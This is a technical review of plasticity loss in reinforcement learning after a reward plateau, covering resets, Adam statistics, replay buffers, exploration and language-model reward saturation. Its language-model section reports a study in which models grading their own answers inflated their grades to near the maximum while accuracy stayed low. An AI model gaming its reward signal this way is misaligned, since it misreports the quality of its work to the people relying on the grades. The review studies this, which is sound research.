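*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) uses two networks that take turns. One acts while the other learns from the same buffer. At each interval the acting network gets fresh weights and the two swap roles, so a newly reset network never controls the robot. Across four robot tasks and two update rates, AltNet's average performance over training was about 38 per cent higher than plain SAC's and 12 per cent higher than SAC's with ordinary resets. On a long plateau of constant reward, both networks would still end up learning only the constant.

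*Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) moves each neuron's weights partway towards random values at regular intervals. Neurons with below-average gradients for their layer move the most. In the main test, an ant-like robot ran for 400 million steps on ground whose friction changed every 20 million steps. None of the 15 runs with the method had a lasting drop in score of 4,000 or more. Such drops occurred in over 40 per cent of runs with plain Adam and with each method that fully resets selected neurons.

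Partial resets would also keep a network changing on a plateau, because some neurons always have below-average gradients. That might prevent the features from becoming identical, but it could slowly erase old skills.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change to the weights that makes a network easy to train again. For each weight matrix W, they seek the closest matrix whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another:

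W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This keeps the directions in which the layer stretches its input but makes it stretch equally in all of them. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, that matrices close to this form limit how uneven the neurons' activity can be. They approximate the formula with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 1 per cent to training time.

The experiments applied FIRE once, halfway through training, to DQN agents on three Atari games and SAC agents on three humanoid robot tasks. FIRE did better than soft resets on all three games and better than a full reset on Asterix, and was competitive with full resets on the other two. Another experiment tested FIRE on a small language model that trained first on one collection of text and then on a larger mixture. A full reset did worse there than continuing with the old weights, because it discarded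 too much of what the model had learned. FIRE did well even after very long training on the first collection.

On a plateau, five rounds might not be enough. Suppose a layer has stored a large constant and so stretches one direction 100 times as much as another. Each round enlarges the weak direction by at most 50%, so after five rounds the ratio is still about 13 to 1. A direction that has shrunk to zero stays there however many rounds follow, because each round only rescales it.

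## What happens when the reward drops after a long constant stretch

Suppose an agent has spent millions of steps under constant reward and values every action in every state at 100. Someone then repairs the reward channel so that it gives 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. The TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 after a wrong action and 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0 after a right one, so at first the agent learns only from wrong actions.

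An agent that kept each estimate separately in a table would do quite well. When an action fails, its estimate drops below 100 while those of untried actions stay at 100, so an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate tries new actions until it finds the right one. A network whose features are nearly identical across states can't search this way, because lowering an action's estimate in one state also lowers it in the states where that action is right.

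Four things can slow relearning after the reward drops. Long training may have damaged the value network's weights, which is plasticity loss in the strict sense. The other three causes lie outside those weights. The optimiser's running averages still reflect gradients from the constant stretch, the replay buffer holds almost nothing but old rewards, and the policy may never try the action that now gives the most reward. Each can produce the same flat learning curve, but they last for very different lengths of time.

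| What slows relearning | How long it lasts if nobody intervenes | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged weights | Possibly for good | Fresh weights |
| Stale optimiser state | A few thousand updates | Clearing the averages |
| Old data in the buffer | Until new data have replaced it | Emptying the buffer |
| Too little exploration | Until the agent stumbles on the reward | Data from another policy |

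Researchers differ on whether plasticity includes the optimiser's state. Lyle and colleagues wrote in 2024 that including it can be useful, and that a loss of plasticity need not be permanent. *SingularClip* (2026) lists out-of-date optimiser statistics as a mechanism of plasticity loss, alongside dormant neurons. For a constant reward, it helps to treat the optimiser separately, because its averages are replaced fairly soon after the reward drops, although they can harm the weights in the meantime.

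### Adam after a quiet stretch

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With the default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, each update computes

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early on, so Adam divides m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ, where t counts the updates since training began. After a few thousand updates this correction has no effect. If the gradient is steady, m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so the weight moves by the learning rate at every update, however large or small the gradient is.

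On a plateau, the gradients are close to zero and both averages shrink towards zero. The counter t is in the millions by then, so the correction no longer compensates. When a steady gradient g arrives, m is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)g after n updates and v is (1 − 0.999ⁿ)g². The step, as a multiple of its normal size, is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The table gives this multiple, along with two variations. The first uses an earlier gradient that was a tenth of the new one instead of zero, and a formula for sudden jumps that Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) derived in *Adam on Local Time*. The second sets both decay rates to 0.9.

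| Updates since the change | Zero gradient before | A tenth of the new gradient before | Zero before, both decay rates 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In the first 12 updates after a stretch of zero gradients, a weight moves as far as it would in 68 ordinary updates. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimiser, gives an upper limit of 3.2 times the learning rate for a step with these settings, reached when the gradient has been zero at every update except the current one. Several consecutive gradients in the same direction produce steps well above that limit, because m adjusts to the new gradient much faster than v does.

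Steps of this size can do lasting harm. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to memorise random labels for MNIST digits, then continued training it on new random labels. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units stopped activating, and the network failed at a task that a new network could solve perfectly. A larger ε and a faster decay for v prevented this. The last column of the table shows why the faster decay helps. A large ε helps because it limits the step when v is small, and an ε as large as the new gradient would keep every step below its normal size. Lyle and colleagues point out that DQN has long used a larger ε than the standard software default, so researchers may have found the fix by trial and error.

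A drop from a constant reward makes this worse because every error is negative or zero, so all the outputs have to fall together. The inputs to a later layer are ReLU outputs and can't be negative, so when a unit's activation has to fall, the gradient step lowers all its incoming weights at once. Take a unit with 512 inputs of about 1 each and DQN's learning rate of 0.0000625. Twelve updates at the inflated step sizes lower the unit's sum by about 2.2, compared with 0.4 at normal step sizes. If the sum was 1 for every network input, the unit stays active after the normal updates but outputs zero for every input after the inflated ones.

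That is a worst case. The target falls by only 1 per refresh, so the gradient may reverse within a few updates, once the outputs have fallen by 1. Reshuffled labels keep the errors large for much longer. An agent with noisy gradients during the plateau would also have a larger v and take smaller steps.

Researchers disagree about whether clearing the optimiser's state helps in general. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) measured how well m matched the current gradient in Rainbow agents on 12 Atari games. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.39 just before each refresh of the target network and about 0 just after. When they cleared m, v and the counter at every refresh, the agents' scores improved. Ellis and colleagues got the opposite result with DQN on ten Atari games. Agents reached 28.8 per cent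 of human performance with plain Adam, 23.5 per cent when they cleared m, v and the counter, and 65.7 per cent when they reset only the counter. Ellis and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used different games, which may explain some of the difference.

After a long plateau, resetting only Adam's step counter has almost the same effect as also clearing its stored averages, because those averages are already close to zero. Either way, Adam starts again as if on a new task. Both methods act at every refresh, so the agent doesn't need to detect that the reward has changed.

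There is also direct evidence that v matters separately from the weights. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) trained two copies of one network along different routes and compared how they responded to ten further updates. Swapping the copies' m values barely changed the difference between their responses, but swapping their v values reversed it, from +0.20 to −0.13. Two networks can therefore learn differently for reasons that aren't visible in their weights.

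### A buffer full of old rewards

With a replay buffer, the new gradient doesn't arrive steadily. After 1,000 steps with the repaired reward, a buffer of a million transitions contains 1,000 new ones. A batch of 32 random draws includes at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.999³² = 0.032

so only about one batch in 32 carries any news of the change. Even that batch usually has 31 old examples in it.

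If the old examples produce no gradient, Adam receives a single gradient spike. The first step is 3.2 times the normal size, and m keeps pushing the weight in the same direction over the following updates, so the weight moves about as far as it would in 32 normal steps. The outputs for the old data are then wrong, and the next few dozen batches pull them back towards 100.

The old data also keep the estimate high for as long as they remain in the buffer. Suppose the new reward is 0 everywhere and the network can't tell old situations from new ones. Training on squared error then fits the average of the old and new targets, so if a share p of the buffer is new, the agent learns as if the reward were 1 − p. The estimate moves toward 100 × (1 − p), which is 99.9 after 1,000 steps, 90 after 100,000 and 50 after 500,000.

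Whether refilling the replay buffer is the bottleneck depends on the agent. Bootstrapping takes as long to lower the value estimate as it took to raise it. For SAC at one update per step, this is much faster than refilling a million-step buffer. For DQN, it takes about 4.6 million training steps, longer than refilling the buffer. Rainbow samples examples with large errors more often, which should also lower the estimate faster, since the new examples have the largest errors.

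*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reported the effect in DreamerV2, an agent that learns to model its environment and predict rewards. The researchers changed the reward at one target in a simulated reaching task, then gave the agent new data only from the zone around that target. DreamerV2 kept overestimating the changed reward because the old data were still in its buffer. When the researchers emptied the buffer when the reward changed, the agent forgot the rewards everywhere outside the zone because it no longer had data from there to train on.

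*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) avoids both failures with a buffer that removes outdated data near new data and keeps the rest. With this buffer, DreamerV2 and two other agents adapted to local reward changes. After a long stretch of constant reward, less of the old data would be worth keeping. The stored rewards are all 1, so dropping them would lose no useful reward information, though the record of which action leads to which state would still be valid.

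### Sudden and gradual change

Emptying the replay buffer has another drawback, because old data make the change in targets more gradual. In a 2024 experiment by Lyle and colleagues, plasticity already declined rapidly when 10 per cent of the labels were replaced at a time. The networks received 40 full sets of new labels, with 100,000 training steps per set.

The same paper examined training just after a complete switch, using a small network that had memorised one set of random MNIST labels. In the first phase, called "erasing", the network became less confident in its old answers and its predictions spread out over all the labels. In this phase, updates to a first-layer unit tended to raise its summed input for all the images or lower it for all of them, which accounts for the jump in dead and linearized units after a change of labels. In the next phase, called "disentanglement", the gradients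 for different images became more diverse, which let some of these units recover.

After the reward drops, the network probably spends a long time lowering its estimates. At first it mainly has to learn that every estimate is too high, and only then which ones are higher than others. This is slow because the target falls by at most 1 per refresh and the buffer mixes in new data slowly.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tested this kind of mixing. One of its methods, task sampling, builds each intermediate dataset from a shrinking share of the old task and a growing share of the new one. A replay buffer has much the same effect on a change in reward, as a side effect. Another method blends the labels. On MNIST images with random labels, a network trained with abrupt task changes fell from 100 per cent accuracy to chance level within 50 tasks. When the researchers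 split each change into two steps, the decline was smaller, and with 50 steps accuracy stayed nearly perfect, apart from a slight loss after about 35 tasks. The paper also proves that gradient descent can follow a changing task from one good solution to the next if each step only slightly distorts the error surface around the current solution. Real networks may not satisfy that condition.

The label-blending method first fades the old labels into a uniform distribution over all the classes, then fades the new labels in, so halfway through every transition the network has the same target for every image. The networks still learned the next task after each of these constant stages. However, the constant stage was only one step in 50, and the constant was not a large number, so a plateau millions of steps long could still turn out differently.

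A large replay buffer slows relearning but probably protects the weights. Emptying it may speed up relearning at first but leave the network with more dead units.

### A policy that no longer tries anything else

Poor exploration can make relearning a million times slower even if the network is undamaged. Suppose an agent has ten actions and picks one at random 1 per cent of the time, and the new reward requires three particular actions in a row that the agent doesn't currently favour. The chance of it taking those three actions from any given step is 0.001³, or one in a billion, compared with one in a thousand for an agent that always acts at random.

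The policy's behaviour on a plateau depends on the algorithm. SAC drifts towards random actions, which prepares it best for the drop. A DQN agent chooses among actions with nearly equal value estimates, so small errors in those estimates determine its behaviour, and after the drop each failure pushes it towards a different action. PPO adjusts its policy according to how much better an action did than the value estimate, and on a plateau that difference is close to zero. However, many PPO programs rescale these differences to a fixed spread before each update, which turns leftover errors into full-size updates. The policy may then wander at random, possibly until it takes one action almost always.

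*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) calls the difficulty of telling exploration problems from lost plasticity the "exploration confounder". The paper's remedy, plasticity injection, also works as a test. It freezes the old final layer and adds two copies of a fresh one, with one copy subtracted from the other. The copies cancel exactly at first, so the injection doesn't directly change the agent's outputs or behaviour. Only one copy then learns. If the agent improves afterwards, its old final layer was part of the problem.

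Plasticity loss and insufficient exploration can also worsen each other. Klein and colleagues list insufficient exploration among the problems that plasticity loss contributes to. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of a PPO agent's action choices significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. A plateau that narrows or widens the policy could therefore change the network's ability to learn as well as the data the agent collects.

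### Agents that had to learn again

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of repeated relearning. A Rainbow agent played a fixed cycle of Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit, and kept its weights and replay buffer throughout. The longest experiments covered 2 billion frames. The agent did relatively well the first time it played each game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually reached a lower score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving.

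Measurements from one game, Alien, help separate the causes. On the tenth visit, the weights changed only 20 per cent as much as on the first, although the agent's loss had grown large. An agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames still changed its weights 75 per cent as much. Poor exploration can't explain why a network with large errors on its data barely changes. The buffer can't explain it either, because it held 1 million frames and so contained only the current game after the first twentieth of each visit. The gradients had collapsed, and fewer than 1 per cent of the units were active in the hidden layers closest to the output.

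As a remedy, Abbas and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a pair, one for the weighted sum and one for its negative, so that one of the two is always active unless the sum is exactly zero. The agent then kept its ability to learn over all the visits, even in a version with fewer weights than the original. It still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it.

This damage built up over many switches, whereas repairing a reward channel is a single switch. The size of the change also mattered. When the agent cycled through variants of one game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout but relearned faster each time in Freeway. The comparison with a reset agent is weaker than the paper's plots suggest, because Abbas and colleagues did not run such an agent and drew its line by repeating the first-visit scores. They ran each condition five times and call the results demonstrative.

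In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion from far more runs, in image recognition and robot control. In one test, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, then two others, and so on. It got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model or worse, at every learning rate shown.

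The robot control experiment used a simulated ant trained with PPO. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and results were averaged over 100 runs. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. A version of Adam tuned for changing tasks helped but did not stop the decline. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so old data in a replay buffer did not cause the decline.

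The researchers then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant. So a network can deteriorate even when its task never changes. But the ant's rewards still varied, and its policy and data kept changing, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a plateau where every target is the same.

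Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few little-used units all the time. For each unit it keeps a running score:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

At a slow, steady rate, the algorithm recycles the unit with the lowest utility in the same way that ReDo recycles dormant neurons. A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its utility is also zero, and the algorithm protects it for a set number of updates so that it isn't immediately recycled again. In one experiment, the replacement rate was 1 in 100,000 units per update, or about one replacement every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units, and the protection lasted 1,000 updates. With this method, the image networks kept learning. The ant also needed a mild penalty on large weights, and with that penalty it kept improving through all 50 million steps at constant friction.

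On a plateau, this method would probably do less than those results suggest. It would replace the dead units first. After that, the newest units would score lowest because their outgoing weights would stay near zero, as they would under ReDo. At the rates above, the method would keep replacing the same five or six units and leave alone the ones that store the constant. A weight penalty would shrink outgoing weights that the network doesn't need, so the method would replace a wider range of units.

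Agents can relearn poorly even when the new situations resemble the old ones. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones over ten rounds, starting with 100 small mazes. Between rounds, depending on the experiment, they scrambled the inputs, replaced the mazes with 100 new ones, or added 100 new mazes to the old ones. When they scrambled the inputs or replaced the mazes, agents that kept their weights did worse on the training mazes than agents that started each round with new weights. When they added mazes, keeping the weights helped somewhat in training but hurt performance on unseen mazes.

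An agent's final training reward had almost no relation to how random its choices were (R² = 0.005), which counts against exploration as the explanation. Large weights (R² = 0.25) and dead units (R² = 0.21) predicted low reward, but only moderately.

Several remedies from agents with replay buffers failed here. The paired ReLUs worked when the mazes changed but not when the inputs were scrambled, resetting the final layer fixed none of the three cases, and plasticity injection did worse than no remedy. Methods that keep pulling the weights towards their initial distribution worked best, especially when combined with layer normalization. However, all three changes altered only what the agent saw, whereas repairing a reward channel alters only the rule for earning reward.

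*Reward Inflation* (2026) reports an experiment in which SAC agents learned to make the simulated HalfCheetah run forwards for a million steps, and then the reward switched to running backwards. Agents trained with 2 per cent "reward inflation" recovered faster than ordinary agents over the next 200,000 steps (eight runs of each, p = 0.044), but later the two groups performed about equally. The researchers do not claim to know why. The ordinary agents' recovery shows that SAC can reverse a well-learned behaviour after a million steps of varying reward.

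### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have held a reward at a non-zero constant for a long stretch and then changed it. In the nearest cases, the constant is zero. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) attributes part of the failure in games with rare rewards to networks that "overfit" to predicting zero. A network can recover from collapsed features, but only one Pong run did.

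*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. It first trained a network to output zero on poor-quality data, then to predict rewards from human feedback. This worked much better than setting every weight to zero, which also makes the network output zero. The pre-trained network's weights were not zero. So some training on a constant target can leave a network able to learn. But zero is the easiest constant to fit, and the paper's aim was a good reward model, so the result is weak evidence about a target of 100.

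The image-labelling task from the 2023 work, with digits as the images, would suit a direct test, because the next image doesn't depend on the agent's choice and exploration is therefore easy. In the first phase, the agent learns the correct labels. In the middle phase, one of four reward rules applies, at γ = 0.99:

| Reward in the middle phase | Value of the right label | Value of a wrong label |
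|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 100 | 99 |
| 0 if right, −1 if wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Pinned at 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Pinned at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the rows separates the effect of a large constant from the effect of a target that doesn't vary. Pinning at 0 removes the variation, and pinning at 1 also adds the large constant. The two varying rules measure the harm from ordinary training over the same period. With a refresh every 500 steps, the pinned estimate gets within 1 per cent of its ceiling after at most 230,000 steps. A middle phase of 2.3 million steps would include a plateau about nine times as long as the climb.

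In the last phase, the right answer for every image moves up by one, so the agent is rewarded for answering 4 to an image of a 3. The researchers should run this phase once with rewards of 1 and 0 and once with rewards of 0 and −1. With only one of these settings, some agents would start with their estimates at the right level and others would start 100 away.

When the reward drops, researchers would save a copy of each agent and continue training from it in eight ways, keeping or resetting the weights, optimiser state and buffer in every combination. The copy that keeps everything is the ordinary wireheaded agent, and the copy that resets everything is a fresh network. Resetting one thing at a time would not be enough, because the causes interact. For example, if fresh weights were paired with the old optimiser state, many units could die in the first dozen updates, making it look as if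 fresh weights didn't help. A ninth copy should start from the weights saved before the middle phase, to show whether the agent has since lost an advantage that a fresh network never had.

With ten runs per reward rule, this takes 40 long runs and 360 short continuations for each version of the last phase, all with small networks. To measure the effect of exploration, the researchers would repeat the continuations with data from a fixed random policy. Any difference between these results and those of agents that choose their own labels would then come from the choice of data.

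The main result would be the number of steps each copy needs to reach, for example, 90 per cent accuracy on the new labels. Training the copies on probe tasks with a new optimiser at the end of the middle phase would isolate the effect of the weights. The researchers should also log the value estimates, because a sudden failure after the switch would point to unstable estimates. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, plasticity loss alone tended to lower performance only gradually.

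The experiment should also vary how long the reward stays constant, from zero steps to ten times the original length. If plasticity falls while the reward climbs and then stays level, holding the reward constant for a billion steps would do little more harm than holding it for a million. If plasticity keeps falling while the reward is constant, something other than the error must be moving the weights, and repeating the runs without weight decay would show whether weight decay is the cause.

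## Language models with saturated rewards

Most of the networks described so far were small and started from random weights. But a language model already has broad skills from training on text when reinforcement learning begins. Its reward can still reach its maximum for reasons unrelated to the task, as Africa and Ting (2025) showed in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* by letting models grade their own work.

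### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In each of 500 rounds, the model answered one of 100 questions and received a reward between 0 and 1. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade of its own answer was used as the reward.

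The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes an output more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline. The baseline here was a moving average of earlier rewards.

On summarization, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy on this task measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Some of the inflation occurred without any incentive, since grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 in the honest condition, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

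The gap was only about 0.20 on film reviews. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still reached an accuracy of 0.75. The self-grade does not directly reward correct sums, so Mistral may have been using a skill it had before this training.

Africa and Ting did not switch the models back to an outside reward afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could still learn the tasks.

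### Updates at the ceiling

In the forum discussion of the paper, a reader noted that Llama's arithmetic accuracy seemed to rise at the end of training and asked what would happen after 600 rounds. The researcher who had posted the paper replied that the rise was within wide error bands, and guessed that once the reward is uninformative, the gradient for the grade vanishes and any remaining gradient comes from the answer itself. It was unclear what that would lead to, and the longer run had not yet happened.

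The update rule supports part of this guess. If the moving average keeps 90 per cent of its old value each round, a constant reward shrinks the advantage to a tenth of its initial size in 22 rounds and to a hundredth in 44. But the same advantage multiplies the gradients of both the answer and the grade, so both should vanish. A gradient for the answer remains only if the reward still varies a little, as it may have done at 0.95. Then most of the movement would be in the answer, because the model already produces the same grade almost every time, which leaves the grade almost no gradient.

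Saturated rewards are less harmful to a language model than a reward plateau is to a value-based agent, because the harm from large target offsets should mostly disappear. REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline has no value network, so no network has to output 100 for every input. Even with a value network, each answer would be a complete episode with a single reward, so the target would be about 1.

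GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason, samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, explain why training stalls on problems that a model nearly always solves. If every answer in the group earns a reward of 1, every advantage is zero. With 16 answers per group and a 95 per cent success rate, this happens in 44 per cent of groups.

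Dividing by the standard deviation can cause trouble when the reward is almost constant. Suppose 15 answers earn 1 and the last earns 0.99. Its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had earned 0. A self-grading model whose grades varied between 0.99 and 1 could therefore keep receiving full-size updates from meaningless differences, much as Pop-Art's rescaling would amplify the small errors left on a plateau.

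### A stalled model can often still learn

Kim and colleagues tested whether a stalled model had become unable to learn. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model already succeeded in 82.6 per cent of its training attempts. They picked 2,147 problems that it got right in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary training on these problems raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks only from 40.6 to 40.7. The researchers then started the model partway through one of its own rare wrong solutions, choosing the starting point so that it recovered about half the time. Training this way on the same problems raised the score to 44.5, slightly more than training on an equal number of new, harder problems (44.0). The model had therefore kept its plasticity but had lacked rewards that differed between answers.

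*RLVE* (2025) reports a similar result for a model whose developers had trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, until its performance stopped improving. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old problems raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours in new environments that adjusted their difficulty raised it by 3.37 points. However, the reward was not constant in the earlier training, and neither later experiment gave the maximum reward regardless of the model's answer.

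Such cases can look alike in a training log. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, distinguishes a saturated run, in which rewards within a group still vary but average close to their ceiling, from a collapsed run, in which all the answers in a group start receiving the same reward early in training. Under a pinned reward, every group would receive identical rewards even if the answers were as varied as ever, so researchers would have to examine the answers as well as the rewards.

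### Moving on to another task

Reinforcement learning can also make a language model's answers less varied, which leaves it with fewer alternatives to try on its next task. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and also in the opposite order. In the first stage, the GRPO algorithm cut the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, by nearly 90 per cent. In the second stage, the GRPO models did much worse than models trained with algorithms that preserve entropy. The results are averages over three runs.

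Petrenko and colleagues attribute the difference to lost exploration, but they did not run a probe task that could detect damaged weights. Their analysis shows that, to a first approximation, the change in entropy depends on how strongly the advantages correlate with the probabilities the policy already assigns to actions. When the reward is pinned and every advantage is zero, entropy stops changing. A language model would therefore lose most of its variety before its reward reaches the ceiling, and little more afterwards.

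Numerical error also caused some of the entropy collapse. Rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format biases GRPO-like updates against unlikely actions. Correcting this bias and switching to a more precise 16-bit format made one algorithm's entropy increase on AppWorld instead of collapsing.

How well a model learns a second task also depends on the first. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat in both orders. The model trained on mathematics first ended 9.6 points below a chat-only model on chat, while the one trained on chat first ended 1.3 points below a mathematics-only model on mathematics. Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training.

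Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found much less rigidity. They trained agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments, including a shopping site and a text-based crafting game. Agents trained in one environment after another learned the later ones well and forgot little. In the crafting game, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on easy tasks scored 98.2 on easy tests and 47.4 on hard ones. Further training on hard tasks raised its hard-test score to 64.0, compared with 57.3 for an agent trained on hard tasks alone, so a near-perfect score on easy tasks had not prevented further learning. On the shopping site, however, the 7-billion-parameter agent that started with easy tasks scored lower on hard tests than the one trained on hard tasks alone, 77.5 against 81.4.

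### Training long after the error is gone

The closest language-model analogue to a long plateau comes from supervised training, in which a model learns to copy example answers. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 32 passes over a fixed set of mathematics examples. The training loss fell from 0.111 after two passes to 0.002 after 32. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to the two-pass and 32-pass versions.

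| Supervised training | Average score before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repair | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The overtrained model had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less. Its next-token choices had also become nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.024 instead of 0.184. The repair averaged its weights with those of the original model, then restored the original values of the few neurons that contributed most to the overconfidence.

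This result suggests that long training on fixed targets can harm a pretrained model that nearly fits them, even without weight decay, which Liu and colleagues did not use. However, their targets still varied between questions, and their second test gave mixed results. An overtrained 8-billion-parameter agent scored lower than the moderately trained one on simulated retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1).

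*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) came closer to testing an uninformative reward. Some copies of Qwen3-0.6B were rewarded for giving a particular pair of answers in a two-turn game. Each had a twin that received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The successful copies gave the target pair in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes and were rewarded for it 90 per cent of the time, so their twins received a reward in roughly 89 per cent of episodes. Schulz then cleared the optimiser's state, keeping only the weights, and trained every copy on a new game.

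The twins, whose near-constant rewards did not depend on their behaviour, learned the new game about as fast as reference copies that had received no reward training. The difference was 0.56 points in the twins' favour (confidence interval −0.22 to 1.50). Copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned faster than the reference copies, by 3.81 points. In this experiment, the near-constant rewards did little or no damage, but brought none of the benefit of informative rewards. The exposure lasted only 64 updates, and in every update each copy also practised a second game with informative targets, which would not happen on a plateau.

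### Does scale prevent the loss?

The studies above used pretrained models with at least 0.6 billion parameters, but the clearest evidence of gradual plasticity loss comes from smaller models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Farias and Jozefiak that found severe loss in a language model with fewer than a million parameters, trained on synthetic text. They also cite a 2026 study by Liu and Mou of a single-layer model, and a study by Cho and colleagues that used models with more than a billion parameters but only eight tasks, which may be too few for the loss to appear.

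Their own experiment, with eight languages in rotation and Vietnamese as the test, was much longer. Each stint on one language lasted 5 billion tokens (word pieces). They cleared the optimiser's state before every language, so old running averages could not explain a slower start. At first, most models learned Vietnamese faster as training went on. The turning point came after 6 language stints for the model with 5 million parameters and after 118 for the one with 314 million. The researchers fitted the formula

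T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters outside the word embeddings and T is the number of stints before learning starts to get worse. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77 per cent. The fit is rough. It gives about 32 stints for the 53-million-parameter model, whose decline began after 54. Extrapolated, it predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for 7 billion, but the latter model is 22 times larger than any in the experiment.

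*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on the extrapolation. OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, did up to 3 per cent worse on an instruction-following test after fine-tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such effect. Both findings fit the extrapolation. But Springer and colleagues attribute the harm to growing fragility, because a weight change of the same size destroyed more of what a longer-trained model knew. That is partly forgetting, and a model can forget while still fitting new examples.

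### Which findings carry over from small networks

Long training can also slow later learning in language models, at least up to a few hundred million parameters. Larger language models lose less plasticity, as Lyle and colleagues had already seen in image networks. Dormant neurons track plasticity loss less closely in language models. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer were dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity without a steady rise in dormancy.

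Feature collapse under a constant target is the hardest result to transfer to language models. In the theory, errors from bootstrapped value estimates push the features of different states together, but GRPO and REINFORCE do not bootstrap. Once their advantages are zero, only weight decay and leftover noise move the weights. Africa and Ting trained LoRA adapters, small added matrices that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay frozen. Weight decay on an adapter pulls the model back towards its original weights, but at their settings an adapter weight with no gradient would take about 3.5 million updates to halve.

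Removing an adapter also erases less than fully resetting a game-playing agent, because it restores the pretrained model and all its original skills exactly, provided that someone has kept the frozen weights. Liu and colleagues' repair also depends on the original weights.

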